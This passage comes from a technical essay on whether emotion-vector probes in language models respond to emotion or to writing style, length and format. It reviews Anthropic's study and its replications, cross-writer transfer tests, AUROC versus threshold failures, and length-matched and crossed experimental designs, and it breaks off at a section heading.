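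Vocabulary also differs within the pairs, even without emotion words. Keeman scored the texts with VADER, a tool that rates sentiment mainly from a list of positive and negative words, and it rated the emotional vignettes as significantly more negative than the neutral texts. Still, the ban on emotion words seems to have worked. He found that none of the strongly positive or negative words in the keyword-free texts named an emotion. The frequent ones included "hand", "block", "wrong", "death" and "died". A second word list, which links words to particular emotions, matched 6.0% of the words in the emotional vignettes and 7.1% in the neutral texts.

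The VADER result still matters for probes because the effect is larger than Keeman's discussion suggests. Dividing his reported test statistic by the number of possible pairings (192 × 192) gives VADER an AUROC of about 0.69 for separating emotional from neutral texts. The same calculation gives about 0.73 for a neural emotion classifier he also tried, which can use context. VADER, a word list, did almost as well as that classifier, so a probe could succeed partly by detecting words such as "died". Whether these words are a confound depends on what the probe is meant to measure. A bag-of-words classifier trained on the pairs would show how well vocabulary alone separates the texts.

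The neural classifier was much worse at naming the emotion, choosing the right one for 5.2% of the keyword-free vignettes compared with 82.5% of keyword-rich texts. Random guessing would have scored 14.3%, but the classifier put much of its probability on disgust whatever the intended emotion was. Keeman interprets this as the same split between detecting emotion and identifying it that he found with probes. The result may instead reflect a small classifier trained on Reddit comments failing to transfer to clinical vignettes.

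He notes that texts meant to evoke loathing may still contain dehumanizing phrases that models associate with disgust, such as describing a child as a scheduling problem. He also notes that scenes of admiration and amazement may be more interesting than their neutral partners, so a probe could be responding to interest instead of the emotion. Apart from these exceptions, the pairs control emotion words, characters, setting and word count well, but the remaining vocabulary and the rhythm of the prose still vary.

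### Anthropic's twelve scenarios

Sofroniew and colleagues tested their vectors on twelve user messages, each meant to evoke one emotion without naming it. In the message for "sad", the user's dog has died after fourteen years together. In the one for "desperate", the user has been unemployed for 18 months and has received an eviction notice. The researchers compared each emotion vector with the activation at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. The vector for the intended emotion generally had a high similarity to that activation.

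This is further evidence that the vectors work without the emotion word, and here the researchers had built the vectors from different texts. But the messages still contain emotional language. The "guilty" message ends with "I feel terrible", and the "angry" one with "I want to scream". One message per emotion also isn't enough to separate the emotion from the topic. The "sad" vector might respond to death or to pets, and we can't tell which from one message about a dog.

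The position where the probe is read adds another uncertainty, because scores there also reflect the model's upcoming reply. The "loving" vector was active for all twelve messages, which the researchers attribute to the model's tendency to respond with empathy.

### Changing only a number

The researchers' next test controls wording much more tightly. They wrote templates with a variable number, such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", and raised $X$ from a safe dose to a dangerous one. According to Anthropic's plain-language summary, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active as the dose rose.

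To see why this controls style so well, consider the change in score between a dose of 1,000 mg and one of 8,000 mg:

$$\Delta s = \frac{(h_{8000} - h_{1000}) \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

Anything that contributes equally to both activations cancels. The two messages have the same writer, format, punctuation and sentence structure, and differ only in one number. Even if $v$ has a large component for clipped prose, that component cancels because the prose is equally clipped in both messages. Length is also the same, or nearly the same when a longer number takes an extra token.

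The prompts still differ in the number, and the "afraid" score could rise just because the number is larger. Templates in which a larger number is harmless or good news would test this, since the score should then stay flat or fall if the probe responds to the situation. A harder problem is that the number can change the model's reply. An overdose calls for an urgent warning, which may have shorter sentences than an answer about back pain. If the activation before the reply already reflects that style, $\Delta s$ again includes some of the style difference.

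A second Tylenol experiment partly answers this worry. The user says they have taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg, feel great, have no more pain and would like more. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the "terrified" vector's score for the two doses across the layers. At the digit that differs, the early layers showed no clear difference, but in later layers the score was higher for the dangerous dose. The difference was largest just before the reply, but it was already present within the user's message. The message's words are cheerful, so a probe that responded to emotional vocabulary would be unlikely to detect terror. To produce the higher score, the model has to combine the dose with knowledge about the drug.

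The effect also seems to hold in another model. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and reports that the vectors again responded to the numbers. The project's web page, *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, describes 24 checks, one for each combination of six templates and four emotions, of whether the score moves in the expected direction. In one template, "afraid" rises with the number of hours someone has gone without food or drink. The 24 checks are not independent, because all four emotions use the same six templates and "calm" would tend to fall whenever "afraid" rises. Random directions would also pass about half the checks.

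Six templates are too few to show how a probe behaves across ordinary text. More templates would help with that, but they would not show whether style affects the score, because the test holds style constant. The invented probe described earlier, which mixed desperation with clipped prose, would pass easily, because its score rises by 0.78 when desperation rises by 1 and the prose stays the same. It would still misrank the assembly instructions and the letter. The numerical templates are strong evidence that the score responds to the situation, but ruling out a response to style requires a test that changes the style and keeps the situation the same.

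### Negation and the choice of layer

Negating a statement about an emotion changes its meaning but keeps the emotion word. Sofroniew and colleagues compared users who said they were feeling an emotion with users who said they were not feeling it. A probe that only detects words should give similar scores to both. In the early layers, the scores at the emotion word were similar and clearly positive in both versions. By the late layers, the score for the negated version had dropped to near zero, while the score for the original stayed high.

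The word "not" is also a surface cue, so this test is less strict than the one with the Tylenol dose, where no single word marks the danger. In both tests, scores from early layers mostly follow the emotional tone of individual words, while scores from later layers take more of the context into account. A vector's success on these tests therefore applies only to the layers where the researchers measured it, and the same kind of probe at an earlier layer could respond mostly to individual words.

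## What does testing on texts from another model or source show?

A probe that detects a writer's habits, such as Claude's mention of sweaty palms in stories about nervousness, will do well on that writer's stories no matter how many are tested. Stories by another writer are a better test if that writer has different habits.

### How a cross-writer test works

A cross-writer test uses two writer models, A and B, and one probed model. Both writers get the same emotions, topics and prompt. The researchers set some topics aside for testing and use the rest to build one probe on A's stories and another on B's. They then score both writers' test stories with both probes, which gives four AUROC values for each emotion.

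The table shows three possible outcomes, with invented numbers. "A → B" means a probe built on A's stories and tested on B's.

| A → A | A → B | B → A | B → B | Most likely explanation |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.95 | Neither probe depends much on habits peculiar to its writer |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.94 | Both probes depend partly on such habits |
| 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.77 | B's stories convey the emotion less clearly |

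The results from A's probe alone can't distinguish the last two outcomes, because its AUROC falls from 0.95 to about 0.75 in both. If B's probe does well on B's own stories, the stories contain enough information to identify the emotion, and A's probe missed it. If B's probe also does badly, the stories are probably the problem, perhaps because B often fails to convey the assigned emotion.

Transfer can also work in only one direction. If B's probe works on both writers' stories but A's probe works only on A's stories, B's is the better one to keep.

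### When the ranking holds but the threshold fails

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a monitor can fail on a new writer's texts even though its AUROC hasn't changed. Suppose a probe gives three of A's fear stories scores of 2.0, 1.8 and 1.6, and three of A's calm stories 0.4, 0.2 and 0.0. A threshold of 1.0 separates the two groups. Now suppose something about B's prose adds 1.2 to every score, so B's fear stories score 3.2, 3.0 and 2.8, and B's calm stories score 1.6, 1.4 and 1.2. The AUROC is still 1.0, but a monitor with the same threshold flags every calm story.

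A probe can instead lose some of its ranking, so that no threshold separates the fear stories from the calm ones. If B's fear stories score 1.9, 0.9 and 0.3 and its calm stories score 1.2, 0.6 and 0.1, a fear story scores higher than a calm one in only six of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.67.

A uniform shift occurs if a writer's style adds the same vector $\delta$ to every activation, because every score then changes by the same amount:

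$$\Delta s = \frac{\delta \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

Researchers can correct a shift in scores between writers without emotion labels by subtracting each writer's average score. This assumes that the two sets of texts are equally emotional on average. If the new texts really are more fearful, the correction removes some of the fear that the monitor should detect. There is no comparable fix if the monitor ranks the new texts less accurately. Reporting false alarms and misses at the original threshold alongside the AUROC helps distinguish these two problems.

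### Predictability can also change the result

A new writer also changes how predictable the text is to the probed model. The usual measure is average surprisal,

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to token $t$ after reading the tokens before it. A model's own stories usually have low surprisal for that model, since it produced them by picking tokens to which it gave high probability. Activations contain the information that the model uses to predict the next token, so they may differ between predictable and surprising text even when the emotion is the same.

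A fall in AUROC on another writer's texts has at least two possible causes. The probe may have relied on the habits of the writer that produced its training texts, or the new texts may be less familiar to the probed model and change its activations in a way that disturbs even a good probe. One check is to compare stories from the two writers that have similar surprisal. Another is to use both writers as probed models. If familiarity explains the fall, each model should give the best results on its own stories. If one writer's stories convey the emotion better, both models should give better results on those stories.

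### What a good result leaves open

Two language models may share stylistic habits because they learn from much the same human writing, in which angry people often speak in short, blunt sentences. If both models write anger this way, a probe that detects only terse prose will transfer from one model's texts to the other's and look like a probe for anger.

The earlier probe, which detects only short sentences and has an AUROC of 0.90, could also score well on a second writer's stories. Suppose this writer has a weaker version of the same habit, with short sentences in 80% of the fear stories and 20% of the calm ones, compared with the first writer's 90% and 10%. The probe's AUROC on the second writer's stories is then 0.80. Someone who saw only the fall from 0.90 to 0.80 might conclude that the probe mostly generalizes, although it doesn't detect fear at all.

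As a simple precaution, researchers can train a surface-feature classifier on A's stories, using only length, punctuation and sentence length, and test it on B's. If the classifier transfers about as well as the probe, the probe's success is little evidence that it detects emotion. If the classifier falls to chance while the probe still performs well, those features can't explain the probe's success on B's stories.

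Different writers may also be given the same prompt. Anthropic's story prompt calls for physical sensations, so a second writer with the same instructions will probably also describe sweaty palms and racing hearts. To find out whether a probe depends on such details, researchers would need to change the prompt as well as the writer, or use texts that people wrote for other purposes.

### Who wrote the stories in the published studies?

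Many studies of emotion vectors since April 2026 have changed the probed model, the model that wrote the texts, or both. One is *Gemotions*, an informal replication on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It probed Gemma-4-31B using 171,000 stories written by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite.

| Study | Writer of the stories | Probed model |
|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
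| Hollowell | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B |
| *Reading Between The Lines* | Claude Opus 4.5 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| *Gemotions* | Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | Gemma-4-31B |
| Hong | Probably Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B |

(The entry for Hong's writer is an inference. He reports that generating the stories took about 16 hours of batched inference, which suggests that he ran the writer on his own hardware.)

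Hollowell deliberately used stories written by Claude, as Anthropic had. He argues that if each model wrote its own stories, a difference between two models could come from what they wrote or from how they represent it. The two main axes of variation among his vectors correlated with human ratings about as strongly as Anthropic's did (0.72 compared with 0.81 for pleasantness, and 0.67 compared with 0.66 for arousal). This is good evidence that the arrangement of the vectors isn't peculiar to Claude's activations, but it doesn't show whether the arrangement depends on Claude's writing habits, because Claude wrote the stories in both studies.

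*Gemotions* changed both the model that wrote the texts and the model being probed. The main axis again ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, but the second, which ran from stubborn and vindictive to serene and nostalgic, didn't match arousal cleanly. Because both models changed, the difference could come from either.

Hong also tested his vectors on texts from another source, twelve short scenarios like those in the Anthropic study. For nine of the scenarios, the vector for the intended emotion had the highest similarity of the twelve vectors. Guessing would get one right on average. This result is encouraging for vectors built on stories probably written by an 8-billion-parameter model, but like the original test, it used only one scenario per emotion.

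### The closest thing to a cross-writer test

Van der Ben and colleagues used every combination of two story writers and two probed models to separate the structure inside a model from the effects of the stories. They say no earlier work had tested the influence of the stories.

At the best layers, the main axis correlated with human ratings of pleasantness about equally well with either model's stories. At layer 23 of Apertus-8B, the correlation was 0.72 with Apertus's stories and 0.75 with Gemma's. At layer 13 of Gemma-4-E4B, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.80. But the agreement depends on the layer, since at layer 12 of Gemma the correlation was 0.77 with its own stories and only 0.06 with Apertus's.

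For arousal, the correlations in both models were much higher with Gemma's stories than with Apertus's. If familiarity were the main cause, Apertus should have done better with its own stories. The researchers conclude that the difference comes from the stories. They suggest that Gemma's vary more in intensity and contain more physical signs of arousal, but they didn't test this. Their conclusion seems right, although Gemma's stories could also be more predictable to both models.

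The two sets of stories also differ in length, which could matter. Apertus's averaged about 215 words and Gemma's about 144, so an emotional passage of a given length makes up less of an average Apertus story. Both sets have only nine stories per emotion, compared with 1,200 in the Anthropic study. Nine stories can cover at most nine of the 100 topics, so the emotions must differ in which topics they cover. Subtracting the average across emotions therefore doesn't remove the effect of topic as it does with Anthropic's balanced design.

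The second axis may also correlate less with arousal because information about arousal has moved to another axis, even if the vectors still contain as much of it. The axes come from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most and orders them by how much variation they explain. Hollowell found such a shift at layer 26 of Gemma 2 27B, where the correlation with arousal was 0.41 for the second axis alone but 0.71 for the second and third together. A similar reordering could explain some of the sharp changes between layers in the results of van der Ben and colleagues.

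The larger limitation is that these correlations don't measure whether a probe built on one writer's stories works on the other's. Two sets of vectors can be arranged the same way but point in different directions, like two copies of a map with one rotated. Sofroniew and colleagues found this in vectors built from dialogues. The vectors for the current speaker's emotions and those for the other speaker's were arranged similarly, but the two vectors for a given emotion were nearly perpendicular, so one would be a poor substitute for the other.

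The arrangement is also fairly easy to reproduce. Sofroniew and colleagues would expect a simple embedding model to show something similar, and Hollowell's results at Gemma's embedding layer partly support this. The replications' agreement on the broad structure is therefore only weak evidence that a probe's scores don't depend on a writer's style. Van der Ben and colleagues have released their stories, so other researchers could calculate the four AUROC values directly from them.

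### What happens on natural documents?

Testing on natural documents changes the writer, format and topics all at once. Sofroniew and colleagues ran their story-based vectors over documents from two large general text collections (Common Corpus and parts of The Pile) and two collections of chatbot conversations. For each vector, they confirmed that the passages with the strongest activation illustrated the corresponding emotion.

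This is useful evidence, because a vector that responded mainly to Claude's storytelling habits would be unlikely to pick out the right emotion in other people's writing. But the highest-scoring passages in a large collection are also the easiest cases. A vector could put intensely sad passages at the top and still rank ordinary ones badly. The published examples don't show the vector's false alarm rate or how many sad passages it missed.

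The same kind of sweep showed that Anthropic's mixed logistic-regression probe, which had predicted emotion labels well on held-out transcripts, failed on natural documents. A uniform shift could explain its very low scores there, and a new threshold would fix that. But the probe also ranked irrelevant passages highest, which is more serious because a uniform shift doesn't change the ranking.

A probe that had learned to use the descriptions of feelings at the start of its training transcripts would have few such descriptions to use in most natural documents. The failure therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of a character's lasting emotion. The researchers suggest that this representation could be nonlinear.

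### Hollowell's sweep

Hollowell ran a more detailed sweep of 47,274 documents (25.1 million tokens) from the same four sources. He describes the top passages as emotionally apt overall, but most of those for "desperate" and "surprised" had no relevant emotional content. The vectors were responding to contractions like "didn't" and to citations or figure labels. A patent for a combustion engine was among the top passages for both emotions.

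The single highest-scoring token was even less reliable. About 52% of the vectors peaked on a token with no conceptual content, such as a number or a punctuation mark. Hollowell ran 200 random directions through the same procedure, and 66% of them peaked on such tokens. So the problem is partly a general one with extreme scores, and the emotion vectors did better than the random directions.

The most common empty peak was a bare digit, which 36 of the 171 vectors had. The digits came from one of the chatbot collections, where tags such as "NAME_1" replace people's names. A sentence like "NAME_1 was overjoyed" is emotional, but the vector's highest score fell on the "1". Eight of the ten vectors in one group of joyful emotions peaked on the same digit in the same document. Changing the source can therefore remove artifacts of the original stories but also introduce new ones.

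The vectors for fear and similar emotions also shared many of their top passages. Hollowell took the top 20 for each of 16 such vectors, 320 in all, and found only 72 distinct peaks. He writes that at these extremes the fear family behaves as "a single racing-heart detector". The story prompt may have caused this, since it asked for physical sensations. If so, a second writer given the same prompt would probably produce vectors with the same problem, and a cross-writer test wouldn't detect it. A racing heart is a reasonable cue for expressed fear, but a monitor for fear also needs to work when the text doesn't mention the body.

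Two of Hollowell's other checks look stronger than they are. He compared the scores of each emotion's own stories with scores on natural text and found that all 171 vectors separated the two by at least one standard deviation of the natural-text scores, with a median of 2.08. Let $\mu_e$ be the mean activation for the stories about emotion $e$, $\mu$ the mean over all emotions, $n$ the mean on natural text and $\hat v_e$ the emotion vector scaled to length 1. The difference in average scores is

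$$(\mu_e - n)\cdot \hat v_e = (\mu_e - \mu)\cdot \hat v_e + (\mu - n)\cdot \hat v_e.$$

The first term on the right is positive for every emotion because Hollowell built the vector from $\mu_e - \mu$. Removing the neutral components doesn't change this. The last term is the general difference between Claude's stories and natural text along that direction, which could be partly a difference in style. The vectors for "playful", "lazy", "amused" and "sleepy" had the largest separation, and Hollowell describes these emotions as having a distinctive register. He also says that the check is about scale and doesn't independently validate what the vectors mean.

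His other check used 723 documents that had produced high scores. For each pair of emotions, he measured how strongly their scores rose and fell together from token to token, and how similar their vectors were. Across all pairs, the correlation between the two measures was 0.907. But vectors that point in similar directions tend to give similar scores on any text. If activations varied equally in every direction, the two measures would match perfectly even on text with no emotion in it. Real activations don't vary equally, so the result wasn't guaranteed, but it isn't strong evidence that the vectors detect emotion in natural documents.

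### An apparent shift in *Gemotions*

*Gemotions* averaged each vector's scores over 5,000 samples from The Pile and 5,000 chatbot conversations. The same five emotions had the highest averages in both collections, in the same order: reflective, lonely, desperate, grief-stricken and heartbroken. The averages were also close, such as 0.048 and 0.050 for "desperate". The project presents the near-identical rankings as external validation.

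A constant shift in each emotion vector's scores seems a better explanation. General web text and requests to a chatbot have very different content, so it would be odd if desperation and grief were among the strongest emotions in both. Activations usually have a large component that barely changes from one text to another. This component can affect each emotion vector's score by a different amount, but it affects a given vector's score by about the same amount in both collections. That would produce the same ranking whatever the texts were about.

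The vectors may still rank individual texts correctly, since the shift would affect every text equally. But the raw averages wouldn't show which emotions are most common in a collection, and a single threshold wouldn't work for every emotion. Subtracting each vector's average score on ordinary text would remove most of the shift.

### Do emotion vectors transfer between labeled datasets?

Datasets with emotion labels let researchers measure mistakes on text from new sources, which a sweep of unlabeled documents can't do. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) took a synthetic dataset of neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions, and found a 50-dimensional subspace of the activations that captured most of the variation between the rewrites. They then tested this subspace on eight human-written datasets in English and five other languages, including Reddit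 comments, tweets, news headlines, Hindi short stories, and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

For each emotion, the researchers compared the average activation in the synthetic data with the average in each human dataset. The cosine similarities averaged between 0.83 and 0.94, depending on the model and on whether the texts were in English. They also trained linear classifiers on activations within the synthetic subspace and tested them on the human texts, where average accuracy was between 39% and 47%.

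Reichman and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of a universal emotional subspace. A single writer's habits could not easily explain success on both tweets and old German plays. But two averages can be highly similar because they share a component common to all texts. For example, suppose one emotion has an average of (3, 1, 0) and another has (3, 0, 1). The parts that distinguish them, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are perpendicular, but the cosine similarity between the full averages is 0.90. To interpret a similarity of 0.9 between fear in tweets and fear in the synthetic data, one also needs the similarity between fear in tweets and, say, synthetic joy.

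Accuracy didn't rise with similarity, which is a further reason for caution. On English texts, the instruction-tuned Llama model had a higher average similarity than the base model (0.93 versus 0.84) but lower accuracy (40% versus 47%). Ministral had the highest similarity on English texts, 0.94, and the lowest accuracy, 39%. Accuracy in this range may still be well above chance, depending on how many emotions a dataset has and how common each one is, but it would be low for a monitor that had to identify the emotion in individual texts.

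The researchers also fitted a linear map from each human dataset's activations to the synthetic ones, with fairly low error. This shows that the two spaces are compatible after an adjustment, but fitting that adjustment for a probe in use requires labeled texts from the new source.

Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, tested more directly whether individual vectors transfer between datasets. Their datasets were tweets, everyday dialogues, crowd workers' descriptions of events, and texts generated by a language model. For each dataset and emotion, they built a vector from up to 200 pairs of texts, with one text expressing the emotion and the other a different one. They counted a vector as correct on a new pair if it gave the higher score to the text with the target emotion. They report that vectors from one dataset work on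 the others with minimal loss of accuracy.

This is close to the cross-writer test, and it includes a change between human writers and a language model. For randomly chosen pairs, the accuracy estimates the AUROC, so the result is evidence that the ranking holds when the source changes. It isn't evidence about thresholds, because both texts in a pair came from the same dataset and any shift that affected the whole dataset would cancel out.

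But the result may depend on the prompts. To build these vectors, Maheswaran and Desarkar put each text into a prompt that either named the emotion to look for or asked the model to infer it, then took the activation at the last token. That activation may mostly reflect the answer the model is about to give. Vectors for "the answer is anger" could transfer well between datasets even if the model represents anger differently when it processes an angry tweet without being asked about emotion.

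In Llama-3.1-8B, their classifier trained and tested on tweets identified which of six emotions a tweet expressed with 54% accuracy at the final layer. Accuracy rose to 79% when the prompt asked the model to identify the emotion. On the texts by a language model, accuracy was 95% even without that instruction. Model-written texts may express emotions more uniformly, which would make them an easy test, but the datasets also differ in other ways. Monitors normally process conversations without such an instruction, so transfer without it is the more relevant test for them.

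## How can texts be matched for length, style and format?

Texts from a new source break the link between emotion and wording only if their writers happen to have different habits. Researchers can also break it deliberately, by choosing or editing texts so that length, style and format no longer vary with the emotion. But choosing or editing texts can weaken their emotional content or add a new difference between them.

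### Matching length

The simplest control is to read the same number of tokens from every text. *Centered Ablation* (2026), a paper on removing concepts from a model's output, used 120 stories for each of four emotions. It skipped the first eight tokens of each story and sampled 16 activations from the rest, so a long story counted no more than a short one.

A longer text dilutes an emotional passage even under a fixed token budget. Suppose a story has 30 emotional tokens and researchers choose 16 of the story's tokens at random. On average, they get 3.2 emotional tokens from a 150-token story and 1.9 from a 250-token story. The chance of missing the passage completely is about 2% for the shorter story and 12% for the longer one.

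Truncation cuts every text after the same number of tokens, which equalizes both length and token position. But it can remove the passage that expresses the emotion. In one of Anthropic's sample stories for "surprised", a woman reads her late mother's bucket list, and only the last item reveals that her mother gave up a baby. Cutting the story before then would remove its biggest surprise. If some emotions tend to build slowly and others are clear from the first sentence, truncation weakens the slower ones more.

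Padding matches lengths by adding to the shorter text, so nothing is cut. *Rift* (2026) used it to check a measure of deception based on the rank of a model's activations, which is roughly how many independent directions they span. The prompts that made the model lie were longer than the honest ones and produced activations with 1.489 times the rank. Adding repeated "Note:" tokens to the shorter prompts until the lengths matched reduced the ratio to 1.326, and the AUROC stayed at 1.000.

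They conclude that the gap comes from deception and not length. But in their own figures, padding raised the honest prompts from 0.160 to 0.179, which closed about a quarter of the gap to the lying prompts, at 0.238. Repeated tokens also add less variety than ordinary text, so this filler may understate the effect of length on rank. If only one class contains filler, a trained probe can also identify the class by the filler.

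Histogram matching selects texts instead of editing them. Researchers sort the texts into length bins and keep the same number of texts per emotion in each bin. For example, a dataset might have 60 short and 40 long fear stories, and 20 short and 80 long calm stories. Keeping 20 short and 40 long stories for each emotion gives both the same mix of lengths but discards 80 of the 200 stories. Devbunova used 30 bins to match chatbot messages, which had a median length of 113 characters before matching, to benchmark questions, which had a median of 248, and kept 1,076 of each.

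The texts that remain after matching on length may be unusual. In Zhang and Zhong's corpus, surprise texts are typically much shorter than sadness texts, so matching would tend to keep the longer surprise texts. Those are more likely to be Qwen's rewrites, so matching could worsen the imbalance in sources.

### Rewriting texts in one register

Researchers can equalize style by having a model rewrite every text in the same register. They might tell it to use plain sentences of 10 to 20 words, avoid exclamation marks and leave the events unchanged.

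The rewriting model introduces its own patterns into the texts. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote messages for Devbunova, for instance, it also filled in answers unasked. Such patterns do the least harm when they affect every emotion equally, so the same model should rewrite all the texts, including those already in the right register, without seeing the emotion labels. It may still treat emotions differently, for example by softening insults more than compliments, which would leave the angry texts with less emotion than the happy ones.

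Some texts also don't fit the new form. Devbunova sorted the chatbot messages by task and rewrote only those that suited a benchmark layout. If researchers dropped the emotional texts that are hard to rewrite in a formal register, they would probably lose many of the most intense ones.

The synthetic dataset that Reichman and colleagues used contains neutral sentences, each rewritten to express several emotions. This controls topic well, because every emotion starts from the same sentences. It does little to control style, because the wording is left to the rewriting model, which may make all the angry versions short and emphatic.

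Deleting punctuation can also change how the model processes a text. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) set the activations at selected tokens to zero while a model answered questions. In layers 7 to 11 of GPT-2, zeroing almost everything except periods and question marks left performance high, while zeroing only those marks reduced it sharply. The pattern was less consistent in the DeepSeek and Gemma models tested. Replacing an exclamation mark with a period is therefore probably safer than deleting it, since the model still gets a token that ends the sentence.

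Researchers can match texts by hand when the collection is small. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts matched for style, length and topic. Each pair framed the same task as either a real request or a test. Keeman applied the same idea to emotion with 192 matched pairs. In a set as small as 16 pairs, the two sides can still differ by chance. If an unnoticed feature appears at random in one text of each pair, there is about an 8% chance that it will be on the same side in at least 12 of the 16 pairs. With dozens of such features, a few will probably be this unbalanced.

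### A crossed design

A crossed design lets style vary but pairs every style with every emotion, so that neither predicts the other. Suppose researchers choose four emotions (desperate, angry, sad and calm), three styles (clipped, plain and flowing) and two lengths (100 and 250 tokens). That makes 24 combinations. If each combination has one story on each of 20 topics, they need 480 stories, or 120 per emotion.

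The invented probe from earlier, which mixes desperation with clipped prose, shows how to read the results. Its score is $(d + 0.8c)/1.28$. Let $d$ be 1 for desperate stories and 0 for calm ones, and let $c$ be 1 for clipped prose, 0 for plain prose and −1 for flowing prose. At a given length, the average scores are:

| | Clipped | Plain | Flowing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Desperate | 1.41 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
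| Calm | 0.62 | 0.00 | −0.62 |

Texts in the same column have the same style, length and topics, and differ only in emotion. The gap between their scores is 0.78 in every column, so the probe responds to desperation. Within a row, where only style differs, changing from clipped to flowing prose lowers the score by 1.25, which is more than the effect of emotion.

The hardest comparison is between desperate stories in flowing prose and calm stories in clipped prose, and the probe scores the calm stories higher, 0.62 compared with 0.16. An uncontrolled dataset would mostly contain the easy comparison, between clipped desperate stories and flowing calm ones, so the probe would look excellent. A probe can therefore pass every comparison within a style and still fail as a monitor for texts in mixed styles.

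The angry and sad stories test whether the probe is specific to desperation. If they score as high as the desperate stories in every style, the probe may be detecting distress in general. Repeating the comparisons at both lengths shows whether the gap between the emotions' scores shrinks in longer texts, as it does when averaging dilutes an emotional passage. The longer stories must describe the same events in more words, without adding any events, so that only verbosity varies.

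Style can also change how strongly the probe responds to emotion. If $\bar s$ is the average score for an emotion and style, the check is a difference of differences:

$$(\bar s_{\text{desperate, clipped}} - \bar s_{\text{calm, clipped}}) - (\bar s_{\text{desperate, flowing}} - \bar s_{\text{calm, flowing}}).$$

This value is zero in the table because the invented style effect simply adds to the score. A large positive value would mean that the probe detects desperation mainly in clipped prose.

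Crossing is even more useful for building a probe than for testing one. When every emotion has the same mix of styles, $c$ averages 0 for each one. The difference between the desperate and calm averages is then (1, 0), so the vector has no component for clipped prose. Researchers can also build a probe on two of the styles and test it on the third.

However, some combinations are unnatural. A story about rage in long, serene sentences may not convey rage, in which case a low score would be correct. Human readers should therefore check every combination. Results for single combinations will also be imprecise. With 20 stories per emotion, the AUROC of a probe that performs at chance has a standard error of about 0.09.

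### What have emotion and persona studies crossed?

Emotion studies more often cross emotion with topic than with style. *Centered Ablation* compared the stories for each emotion with the stories for the other three, so both groups shared a genre and topics. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) had a model respond to each combination of scenario and event in each of six emotions. The responses expressed the intended emotion 98.85% of the time, and 98.96% of the time on a held-out set.

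The activations at the last input token, which was identical for all six emotions, began to form separate clusters at layer 9. The token can't explain the clusters, but the prompts specified different emotions, so the clusters may reflect the instruction. The responses could also differ in style.

Success rates this high aren't guaranteed. In *Centered Ablation*, an automated judge detected the intended emotion in 57–93% of the models' ordinary stories, depending on the emotion. It often confused happy with proud and afraid with nervous. Requiring a particular style would probably make the writer's task harder.

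Researchers could also cross narration with emotion. In its prompt, Anthropic asked for a mix of first-person and third-person stories but didn't set the proportion for each emotion. Three of the five published samples for "angry" are in the first person, compared with none of the five for "desperate". Five stories per emotion are too few to establish an imbalance, but researchers could easily count the rest.

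*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) used only third-person descriptions to compare 21 emotions across twelve models. It cites earlier work by Jeong showing that role-play and first-person generation can shift an emotion's direction. Jeong studied how models generate text, so first-person stories that a model only reads may not have the same effect.

Persona studies have a related problem, because a persona prompt is extra text. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) trained a probe to distinguish kinds of sycophancy in scenarios with a persona prompt, then tested it on scenarios without one. The prompt shifted the activations by a large constant amount, so the researchers also reported results after standardizing each set separately, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Like subtracting each writer's average score, this is fair only if both sets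 contain a similar mix of the kinds of sycophancy.

New probes trained on the scenarios without personas separated three kinds of sycophancy almost perfectly. Persona wording therefore isn't needed to tell them apart, but the original probe may still have relied on it. The transfer test is better evidence of whether it did.

### Do stories and dialogues give the same vectors?

Sofroniew and colleagues compared their story vectors with vectors from dialogues between a person and an AI. A model wrote the dialogues on the same 100 topics, with an emotion chosen at random for each speaker, so a vector for one speaker's anger averaged over many emotions in the other.

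The researchers scored the twelve scenarios with implicit emotions with both the story vectors and the dialogue vectors for the current speaker's emotion. For each emotion, they calculated $r^2$, the share of the variation in one set of scores that a linear fit to the other explains. The mean $r^2$ was 0.66, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.81.

That is fairly strong agreement, given that the dialogues had a different layout and six to ten exchanges each. But about a third of the variation was not shared, and twelve scenarios give only a rough estimate for any one emotion. A high $r^2$ also doesn't show that a threshold chosen for the story vectors would work for the dialogue vectors.

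Other comparisons changed only the frame around the text. The researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names and presented the dialogues either as plain transcripts or as a story told by the Assistant. Both versions gave vectors highly similar to the original dialogue vectors. The same was true of the story vectors when the original stories were presented as the Assistant's answer to a user. The researchers infer that these representations aren't tied to the Human and Assistant characters.

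The results suggest that speaker labels and the chat frame have little effect on the direction of the vectors. This is partly a result of the method. Subtracting the average across emotions removes anything a frame adds equally to every activation, so the vectors change only if the frame affects some emotions differently from others. A frame could still shift the scores of new texts even if the vectors stayed the same.

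Agreement between the story and dialogue vectors is a broader test, but a language model wrote both sets of texts, and both prompts ask it to show the emotion without naming it. If the model gives desperate characters clipped sentences in both formats, both vectors will partly represent clipped prose and agree partly for that reason. Van der Ben and colleagues say that texts independent of any model would be a stronger control for their own study, and such texts would be a stronger control here too.

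### What if the style is part of the emotion?

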